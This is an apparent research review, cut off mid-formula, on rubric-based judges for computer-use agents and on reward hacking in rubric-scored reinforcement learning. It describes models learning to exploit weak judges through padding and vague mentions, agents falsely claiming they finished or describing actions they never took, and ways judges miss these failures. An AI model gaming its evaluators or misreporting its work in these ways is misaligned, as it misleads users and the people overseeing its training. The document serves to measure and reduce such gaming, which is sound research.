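A computer-use agent operates websites and desktop programs as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its success is often easier to see than a robot's. A web page shows the price and date of a booking, whereas a camera image may not show whether a peg is fully in its hole. The amount of evidence makes judging difficult, because an attempt can leave dozens of screenshots and any of them may contain the detail that determines whether the task succeeded. The agent also usually finishes with a written answer, which may describe actions it never took.

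Several judges for computer-use agents use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a model checks one by one. Web-Shepherd uses its rubric to score an action before the agent takes it, while Microsoft's Universal Verifier uses one to judge an attempt after it ends.

### Scoring an action before the click

Trying a task several times and keeping the best attempt works for maths problems, but not for tasks with actions that can't be undone, such as booking a non-refundable flight. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a model to judge individual steps. The model first writes a checklist from the instruction, usually with three to five items. The items are deliberately coarse. For example, setting two filters counts as one item, "filtering", so the agent can set them in either order.

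At each step the agent proposes several actions. For each proposal, Web-Shepherd reads the page and the history, writes a short assessment, and marks every item Yes, In Progress or No. The score uses the probability of each label. With $L$ items, action $a$ on page $o$ scores

$$r(o,a)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl(P_l(\text{Yes})+0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\bigr),$$

and the system averages this over five responses. (The published formula lacks the outer brackets, but the text computes both probabilities for each item.)

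Suppose the task is to put the cheapest tent under $100 in the shopping cart, and the checklist items are "search for tents", "limit the price" and "add the cheapest tent". The agent has searched, and now proposes to type 100 into the maximum-price box. Because it would still have to press "apply", Web-Shepherd might give the second item a probability of 0.2 for Yes, 0.7 for In Progress and 0.1 for No, so the item scores $0.2+0.5\times0.7=0.55$. If the first item scores 1 and the third 0, the action scores $(1+0.55+0)/3\approx0.52$. An action that ignored the price would score less, so the agent would type the number.

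Kim and colleagues trained the model on recordings of people doing 851 web tasks, together with wrong actions that other models had proposed at the same steps. To test it, they gave it one correct action and four wrong ones at every step of new tasks. The eight-billion-parameter version ranked the correct action first at every step in 85% of the tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. GPT-4o, using the same checklists, did so in 15%. All scores on this part of the test are multiples of 5%, which suggests that it contains only 20 tasks. On the largest part, with about 120 tasks on unfamiliar kinds of website, the eight-billion-parameter version scored 61% and GPT-4o scored 12%.

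The same model was much more accurate when the score used the probabilities of its labels instead of the labels alone. Averaged over the four parts of the test, it got every step right in 15% of tasks with only the labels from one response, 48% with the probabilities from one response, and 64% with the probabilities from five. Without the probabilities, many actions probably tied, because three items with three possible labels allow only seven different scores.

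Web-Shepherd also helped agents finish tasks. On 165 WebArena tasks, GPT-4o-mini alone succeeded 23.6% of the time. When it proposed five actions at each step and Web-Shepherd chose among them, it succeeded 34.5% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own proposed actions, the rate was 24.2% with a checklist and 15.8% without one. The gain of 10.9 points is over GPT-4o-mini with no judge, although the paper's abstract describes it as a gain over GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Kim and colleagues left it to later work to use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning.

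### One rating or a list

Papers on robots rarely compare one question with several using the same model and the same evidence. Kim and colleagues came close to this comparison by asking GPT-4o either to rate each action's helpfulness from 1 to 5 or to mark the items of a checklist. The table shows how often GPT-4o ranked the correct action first with each method. Random guessing would do so 20% of the time.

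| How GPT-4o judged the action | New tasks | New websites | New kinds of website | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating from 1 to 5 | 28.8% | 26.4% | 33.6% | 37.7% |
| Checklist written by GPT-4o | 39.4% | 32.4% | 36.9% | 34.8% |
| Reference checklist | 46.5% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 53.6% |

With its own list, GPT-4o gained 3 to 11 points on three parts of the test and lost 3 on the fourth. With the reference list, it gained 16 to 26 points on all four parts, so most of the benefit for this model depended on having a good list. The reference lists may also have contained hints, because GPT-4o wrote the lists in the training data after seeing how a person had done the task, and such lists reveal part of how to do it. The test also measures how well a model chooses the next action, which is a different problem from deciding whether a finished task succeeded.

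Web-Shepherd's own lists sometimes contained items that no agent could complete. One item required a filter that the website didn't have, and another required a visit to a customer reviews section that didn't exist. Such errors can happen when a model writes its list before seeing the site.

### How the Universal Verifier reaches a verdict

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, designed a judge for finished attempts. Their Universal Verifier normally runs on GPT-5.2 and works in eight steps:

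1. The model reads the instruction, without the recording, and writes criteria worth different numbers of points. Another query checks whether any criterion depends on another.
2. It scores the criteria from the agent's written actions alone, without screenshots.
3. It rates every screenshot from 0 to 10 for its relevance to each criterion, and the system keeps the most relevant few per criterion. If two screenshots tie, the later one takes precedence.
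4. It examines the selected screenshots and writes down what each one shows.
5. It removes conditional criteria that turned out not to apply, and checks what the list assumed against what the screenshots show.
6. It scores all the criteria again with this evidence. Where the agent's account and a screenshot disagree, the screenshot decides.
7. A separate query looks for things the agent did that nobody had asked for.
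8. Another query decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

A final analysis sorts any failures by type. To reduce random variation, the system can run the last three steps several times and take the median score and the majority verdict.

One task was to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. Its checklist had three criteria: identifying the product, finding it on Amazon, and taking the purchase to the point where the agent needs permission to pay. The early screenshots were relevant to the first criterion and the last ones to the third. Choosing screenshots separately for each criterion keeps an early page that a judge would miss if it looked only at the last screenshots.

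For a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier made 65 model calls, 47 of them to rate the screenshots. Each of those 47 calls rates one screenshot against all the criteria, so a fourth criterion would add at most five calls if the system kept five screenshots for it. Splitting the task into criteria therefore adds few calls compared with finding the evidence, and a smaller model can do the rating.

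The verifier scores the list twice because a model that sees the screenshots from the start may use them to fill gaps in the agent's account. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the summary of the model's paper on the agent's screen gave 2.8%. Rosset and colleagues note that human judges would probably miss such an error too.

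### Criteria that apply only sometimes

The list produces what Rosset and colleagues call the process score, which measures how well the agent worked. If $A$ is the set of criteria that apply, $e_i$ the points earned on criterion $i$ and $m_i$ the points available, the score is

$$r_{\text{proc}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}e_i}{\sum_{i\in A}m_i}.$$

This is a weighted average that allows partial credit, but the set $A$ can change from one attempt to the next. One user wanted to know the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or to be told that there were no direct flights. The checklist allotted 2 points for running the search, 7 for finding out whether direct flights existed, and 4 for reporting the seat price. Direct flights existed, and the agent earned $2+7+1=10$ of 13 points, or 77%. If there had been none, the last criterion would have dropped out of $A$,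 and the agent could have scored 9 out of 9.

In the drawer task, "is the drawer open?" could be a conditional criterion that applies only if the robot finds the drawer closed. With a fixed list, the designer has to predict whether the drawer will be closed, whereas a conditional criterion lets the judge decide after seeing the recording. The judge can then also be wrong about whether the condition applied.

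### Faults in generated lists

While developing the verifier, Rosset and colleagues found recurring errors in checklists written by a language model. They estimate informally that fixing the checklists accounted for about half of the improvement in the verifier's agreement with people.

A phantom criterion requires something the task doesn't. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by any of the performers on Spotify. An early checklist also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three criteria, the same work earned 5 of 6 points and passed. Phantom criteria fail attempts that gave the user everything they wanted, which is the opposite of what a coverage gap does. The problem is worse under the all-must-hold rule, where one invented requirement rejects every attempt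 that doesn't meet it.

When one criterion depends on another, a single mistake can lose points several times. Another task was to list the members of the boy bands NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. If both criteria require Kirkpatrick, the agent loses points for the name and again for the net worth. The improved verifier scores each criterion according to what the agent had reason to believe at that step, so it deducts points only for the name.

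Repeated punishment is a problem for weighted averages in particular, because a second failed criterion doubles the weight of the mistake without anyone having chosen that. Under all-must-hold, the attempt has already failed because of the wrong name, so a second failure changes nothing. But with the remedy, the agent earns full marks for reporting the wrong man's fortune, so its total can look respectable even though the answer is useless to the user.

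The third fault appeared in early versions, where a single query both wrote the criteria and scored them. The model tended to write criteria that matched what the agent had done, or lenient ones that it could see the agent had met. Hiding the recording while the model writes the list prevents this, but then the list can't mention anything surprising that happened during the attempt.

### Looking for what nobody asked for

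One agent had to compare the shipping costs of a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone. It added the sensor to the shopping cart. No criterion forbade this, because a list written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do by accident. The verifier's side-effect query checks the attempt again for such actions. If it finds one, the verifier deducts points according to how serious the action was and almost always judges the outcome a failure.

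For the drawer task, this query could reveal a broken cup, which none of the four questions covers. It can therefore fill gaps in the questions, but only those that involve unwanted actions. A requirement that the agent ignored is not a side effect, so the outcome verdict would have to reflect it.

Nobody knows how reliable the side-effect query is. Across several thousand attempts, the verifier reported at most two side effects per hundred attempts. At that rate, the 246 attempts that people labelled would contain about five at most, too few to measure how often the verifier misses a side effect.

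### Why the final verdict needs more than the list

An agent may find the right product and then reach a login page it has no password for. It gets full marks for process because it worked correctly, but the user still doesn't have the product. Rosset and colleagues therefore judge the outcome separately from the process score. For the outcome, the model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It may accept an answer that rounds $5.95 to $6, but it should not accept an invented fact or the purchase of a warranty the user didn't request.

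The Universal Verifier therefore uses a checklist to organise the evidence, then bases its verdict on a final question about the whole task. An attempt can score well on the list and still fail, as the boy band example might. The answer to the final question can also reflect something the list left out, which no fixed rule for combining the list's scores can do. Because the verdict depends on this final question, the verifier's accuracy is little evidence of how well a verdict computed from separate answers would work.

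Using the process score as the only reward would be risky, because an agent might learn to prefer routes that end at a login page, where stopping loses no points. The verifier deducts points for giving up after a single failed attempt, which would limit this, but the two rules don't specify how much effort is enough, so the model has to judge that.

### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with human labels on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small computer-use agent. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts at WebTailBench tasks. Annotators from Browserbase, an outside company, labelled 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, with two people judging each attempt. The researchers released both sets as CUAVerifierBench.

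Their main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of attempts on which the judge and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "success". A judge that always answers "failure" would be correct on about 83% of the 106 attempts, but its kappa would be 0.

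They tested two older judges on the same attempts. WebVoyager's judge comes close to asking a model one question about the whole task. The model sees the agent's final answer and all the screenshots, or the last 30 if there are too many, and gives one verdict. WebJudge first extracts key points from the task and picks up to five relevant screenshots, then gives one verdict based on these and the agent's actions. The table shows agreement about the outcome. The false negative rate is the share of successes that the judge rejected.

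| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 attempts | False positives | False negatives | Kappa, 106 attempts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
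| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the fewest false positives on both sets, but it rejects almost a third of the successes. The published rates imply that the first set has 81 successes and 59 failures. The verifier rejected about 26 of those successes and accepted, on average, less than one failure. For training, rejecting a success is usually safer than accepting a failure.

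On the second set, more than a third of the verifier's positive verdicts were wrong, even though its false positive rate was only 8%, because only about 18 of the 106 attempts had succeeded. The verifier accepted roughly 12 or 13 of those successes and about 7 of the 88 failures.

The misses also matter when people use the verifier to measure an agent's success rate. On the full WebTailBench, the benchmark's own judge credited Fara-7B with 39.6% of the tasks and the Universal Verifier with 23.2%. If the verifier's error rates on the 140 attempts held there too, the true rate would be about $(0.232-0.01)/(0.68-0.01)\approx33\%$, so the first figure would be more than 6 percentage points too high and the second about 10 points too low.

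The result on the first set is probably somewhat optimistic, because the same 140 attempts guided development. The lead author tried 32 versions over three weeks, and kappa on these attempts rose from near zero to about 0.7. Kappa also varied by chance, from 0.64 to 0.71 across repeated runs with identical prompts. Agreement can be much lower on other data, as it was for WebVoyager's judge. In its original validation on 300 tasks, a version using GPT-4V had a kappa of 0.70 with human labels, about the same as the agreement between people.

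### Labels from people who had seen the verdict

The 106 attempts weren't used in development, but their labels aren't independent of the verifier. The annotators first judged each attempt on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. The kappa of 0.58 is based on the labels after this second stage.

The verifier's kappa with the annotators' first, independent labels was 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. The verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that the annotators had labeled successes, and its false positive rate was 5%. Rosset and colleagues' claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other holds only for the labels people gave after reading the verifier's reasoning.

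The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. Some of these corrections were clearly right. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly and an annotator accepted the attempt, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the same results. In another task, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user.

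A detailed argument can also persuade people when it is wrong. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have shown some annotators an equally detailed argument for the opposite verdict. The true agreement probably lies between 0.39 and 0.58. Even in the first stage, the annotators saw the verifier's list of criteria, though without scores. The list may have drawn their attention to the points the verifier checked, which would favour the Universal Verifier over the other two judges.

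### Does the list or the model explain the result?

Both older judges became stricter when run on GPT-5.2. Their false positive rates fell, but their false negative rates rose, and WebJudge's kappa on the 140 attempts dropped from 0.44 to 0.33. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, because no other judge matched its kappa when using the same model.

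Their tests with weaker models support this. On the 140 attempts, the Universal Verifier running on GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge on the same model. With o4-mini it had 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. But with GPT-4o the Universal Verifier still accepted 36% of failures, so the very low false positive rate needed GPT-5.2 as well as the design. When GPT-5.1 scored a list that GPT-5.2 had written, kappa was higher, at 0.74, with 12% false positives and 14% false negatives. A designer who minds missed successes more than false rewards might prefer that version.

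Compared with WebVoyager's judge, the Universal Verifier has criteria, selected screenshots, the agent's action history and rules about what users forgive, and it makes dozens of calls instead of one. The in-house experts followed the same rules when they labelled the 140 attempts, while the older judges kept their original prompts. Rosset and colleagues didn't remove the verifier's parts one at a time. To show how much the criteria contribute, they could give a model the same screenshots and rules but ask it about the whole task, without a list of criteria.

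They also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to write the verifier's prompts from scratch. It reached a kappa of around 0.55 in about a day. It mostly made small corrections for individual failures, whereas the human expert had used the failures to derive general rules, such as separating trivial flaws from critical ones. It found further improvements when it started from the expert's finished prompts. Those results come from the same 140 attempts, where a gain of a few hundredths can be luck.

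### A weighted score and a perfect one

The combination rule can change how capable an agent appears. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a desktop with 17 web applications, filled with the emails, bank transactions and orders of one fictional user, Michael Scott from *The Office*. The benchmark has 184 tasks, such as sending a colleague $100 with a note after checking that she is in the contacts. A coding agent wrote a rubric for each task, and at least two of the researchers checked it. The rubrics have 3 to 13 criteria, 6.5 on average.

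The judge, a small Gemini model, answers one question per criterion and sees the entire attempt each time, up to 100 screenshots. Each task's score is the weighted average of these answers. Jang and colleagues report the mean score over all tasks and also the share of tasks in which every criterion held:

| Agent | Average weighted score | Every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 55.4% |
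| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.1% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 42.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.0% | 2.7% |

Both columns rank the agents in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. Claude Opus 4.6 scores about twice as high as the larger Qwen model on the weighted score and seven times as high on the strict measure. The weighted score may give half the points to an agent that checks the contacts, opens the transfer page and stops, even though the user wanted the money sent. In training, those points would reward the agent for its partial progress. The most common failure in the benchmark was similar, with agents declaring the task finished too early.

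Failures also cluster within tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 met all the criteria in 55% of tasks, but if it had met each criterion independently 82% of the time, it would have done so in only about 27% of tasks with 6.5 criteria. Small judging errors add up, though, as they do whenever every criterion must be met. If the judge wrongly and independently rejected 2% of the criteria that an agent had met, about 12% of the perfect attempts would no longer count as perfect. Jang and colleagues took the judging method from an earlier benchmark and rely on that benchmark's checks against human judgement.

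### Work that a later step undoes

An agent can meet a criterion and later undo it, for instance by adding the right tent to the cart and then removing it. Web-Shepherd's prompt has the model mark an item Yes if the agent has completed it either now or earlier in the history. Read literally, this rule still counts the tent after the agent has removed it, which is the weakness of crediting each condition when it first holds.

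*CUA-RECOVERY* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases each criterion on the whole attempt and the final state of the machine, so the judge can check whether the work survived. The benchmark tests whether agents notice and repair their earlier mistakes. Like MyPCBench, it reports both a weighted score and the share of tasks that meet every criterion, and the gap between the two is even wider than in MyPCBench. When Claude Opus 4.8 resumed its own failed attempts right after the decisive mistake, it earned 35% of the weighted points but completed none of the tasks in three tries each. GPT-5.5 earned 65% and completed 20%.

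The evidence given to the judge matters too. Many agents can type commands as well as click, and those commands may change files without any visible change on screen. Hu and colleagues gave their judge the commands and their output along with the screenshots. They report that GPT-5.5's result on MyPCBench rose from 45.1% to 85.0%, and argue that judging from screenshots alone underrates such agents. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the 85.0% counts a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded, while the 45.1% appears to count a single run. The main results in *MYPCBENCH* list GPT-5.5 at 29.3%, so the 45.1% may come from a different configuration.

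Judging each step as it happens would miss many of the mistakes that Hu and colleagues collected. The median mistake became visible 17 steps after the agent made it. In 361 of 602 failed attempts, the first clear evidence of the mistake came at the last step. In one of them, the user asked for his usual salad order. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 and continued without it. The error became visible at step 43, when the agent reported that it had placed the order.

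## Training against a list of criteria: what rubric rewards for text show

Rosset and colleagues measured the Universal Verifier's errors on a fixed set of recordings. An agent can learn to exploit such errors during training, so a judge that does well on recorded attempts may be wrong far more often about the attempts it rewards in training.

The most direct experiments on this problem use rubrics to reward written answers to medical and science questions. There seems to be no controlled study of a robot or computer-use agent learning to exploit a list of questions, so any lesson for those agents has to be inferred from the results on text.

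### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. A judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the learning algorithm, GRPO, made answers that scored above the average of those 16 more likely.

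They trained twice in each domain and changed only the judge. Beforehand, they had compared each judge with the majority vote of a panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on the untrained model's answers:

| Judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
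| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

(The errors here are shares of all criteria, so they are not the false positive and false negative rates defined earlier.)

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked which criteria the judge had started to credit since the last check. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

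The exploitation rate probably overstates how much the model learned to fool the judge. It starts at 39%, although the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria, because a criterion that the judge sometimes misjudges can count as a new credit repeatedly. Once the model stops improving, real new credits become rarer, which raises the rate even if the model has learned no new shortcut. HealthBench, an outside test using medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, gives better evidence. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

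The two judges differed much less on fixed answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain, using a score on which 100 is perfect. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong judge scored about 80 in both. Judges four to six points apart on this test therefore produced one run that got worse and one that kept improving. The panel members also scored about 80, so some of the credits they rejected may have been correct. Each run used a single random seed, but the exploitation rate rose by a similar amount when 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were trained with the weak judge.

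### Credit for things the answer leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort, by cause, 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly marked a criterion as met. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same for both.

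The first cause is a reason to split criteria, because a judge can't overlook half of a criterion that has only one requirement. This suggests that a VLM might wrongly answer yes to "is the cup in the drawer and the drawer closed?" because the drawer is closed, while two questions would at least check each fact separately.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving only general remarks. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead, the two judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some answers, but the rates are so high that this probably doesn't explain most of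 the credits given after the required content was deleted.

In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit for asking. GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of the others in its group, so this kind of error can raise a vague answer's reward above the group average and make the model more likely to give such answers.

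A similar deletion test should be possible for robots, although this too is an inference. A designer could remove the frames that show the cup entering the drawer and ask the VLM again whether the cup is inside. If the answer is still yes, it is probably based on something other than those frames.

### A correct judge with an incomplete list

The second failure that Mahmoud and colleagues describe can occur even if every verdict is right. They compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, training had changed the answers as follows:

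| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics mostly reward an answer for containing something. In a sample of 500 prompts, such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. After training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. It is easy to list facts an answer should mention but hard to list every way it could be padded or subtly false. This is probably why the answers grew longer and contained more false claims, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics.

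A stronger judge wrongly gives credit less often, but it can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric, such as one about false claims. With the stronger judge, the loss in overall quality shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, presumably because the runs with the weak judge had both problems. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained one.

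The judges without rubrics still had instructions to score the qualities in the table, along with safety, and to count false claims. These instructions penalized long and careless answers. Human readers might weigh these things differently.

A list of criteria for a kitchen robot could easily have the same imbalance, though a question about side effects, like the Universal Verifier's, might catch some of what the list leaves out.

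### How easy points replace the essential one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal but attributes much of it to the combination rule. The usual rule is a weighted sum. If $s_i$ is 1 when criterion $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is its weight (negative for something the answer should avoid), the reward is

$$R=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}\right),$$

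where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. When all the weights are positive, this is the weighted average from the first section.

Suppose that someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack, and the rubric has four criteria of equal weight:

- The answer tells the user to call an ambulance now.
- It tells the user not to drive.
- It lists possible causes.
- It recommends a follow-up appointment.

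An answer that gives only the two urgent instructions scores 0.5. An answer that leaves out the ambulance, the first criterion, but meets all the others scores 0.75, because the easy criteria make up for the essential one.

Researchers found the same incentive in real rubrics before any training. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

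They then trained Qwen3-4B with the weighted sum and measured two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

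### Grouping criteria that must hold together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if everything in it holds. Let $I_k$ be the criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The group's weight is the sum of its members' weights, $W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$, and the reward is

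$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

In the heart attack example, the two urgent instructions could form one group and the other two criteria another. The answer that omits the ambulance then loses its credit for "do not drive", and its score drops from 0.75 to 0.5, the same as the urgent answer's. The better answer still doesn't come out ahead, because one group can compensate for another. ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, such as "delays urgent care". An answer that triggers the clause loses all credit for that group.

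The table compares ProRubric with other ways of using the same medical criteria. The figures for the trained models are averages over three training runs:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
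| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening answers by 42% or changing the weights recovered almost nothing. The gain from grouping can't come entirely from the strict rule that every criterion in a group must hold, because partial credit worked equally well, as did a single overall score. Few training experiments compare separate verdicts with a single verdict based on the same criteria. In this one, the single verdict did better by 10.7 points.

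Grouping also has a drawback that the formula does not capture. The judge reads each group as one description and returns one verdict, so it has to assess compound criteria, which caused a third of the errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. A designer could instead ask the questions separately and apply the all-must-hold rule within each group.

No version in the table returned to the untrained model's level of appropriateness. The training data can't be the reason, because a model that imitated example answers from the same dataset scored 66.3. Part of the reason is that extra material still raises the reward. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The remaining loss is also consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics leave out important requirements. Both explanations could be true, but the experiment shows only that the combination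 rule accounts for part of the loss.

The effect also depends on the subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. A model can often meet a medical criterion just by mentioning something, which takes only a few words. A robot can't meet a condition by mentioning it, so compensation might be weaker in robotics. But some physical subtasks are much easier than others, so a robot could still earn points for the easy ones and skip the hard one.

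### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left the criteria and weights alone but hid a random share of them at every training step. If $m_i$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that the system drops, the reward becomes

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_i m_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i m_i w_i}.$$

All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a list of points, is rewarded only when that criterion is among those remaining.

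They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on other benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table gives the stronger judge's scores:

| Test | Share of criteria hidden | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
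| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the model trained without dropout did better at its peak than the model trained with dropout did on average later on. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more, but finding the peak requires a trustworthy outside judge. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than hiding none. Each setting was run only once.

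Dropout adds almost no computation, because the judge grades the full list in one call anyway. It also leaves the average reward signal nearly unchanged, since every criterion is equally likely to be dropped. It does add noise, especially when an answer's advantage over the others depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout works, not as an established mechanism.

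Duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria measure the same thing and each is dropped half the time, all three are dropped together in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved results further at every model size.

Dropout can't add a requirement that nobody wrote down, and it seems poorly suited to short lists. The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' sample had about 26 criteria each. With only four questions about a drawer, dropout would remove "is the cup inside the drawer?" at some training steps, and the robot would be rewarded for closing an empty drawer.

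### Adding a test of what the answer should leave out

Adding general criteria to a list that covers too little of what can go wrong hardly helped in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The paper added two to every medical rubric, one requiring everything in the answer to be necessary and the other requiring everything to be correct. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's in 4.3% of cases with the two criteria and 3.1% without them. A likely reason is that a long answer can fail both criteria and still score well if its length helps it meet many others.

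Their own reward, FORK, makes these qualities a separate factor. It treats the usual rubric score as recall, the share of the required content that the answer contains, and adds precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The calculation has four steps:

1. A language model divides the answer into sentences.
2. It decides which sentences help to meet each criterion. Every criterion has one point of credit, which those sentences share equally, so three sentences that repeat the same advice get a third of a point each.
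3. It sets a threshold, and sentences with less credit count as unnecessary.
4. It checks each sentence for factual errors.

The reward combines precision $P$ and recall $C$ in a weighted harmonic mean:

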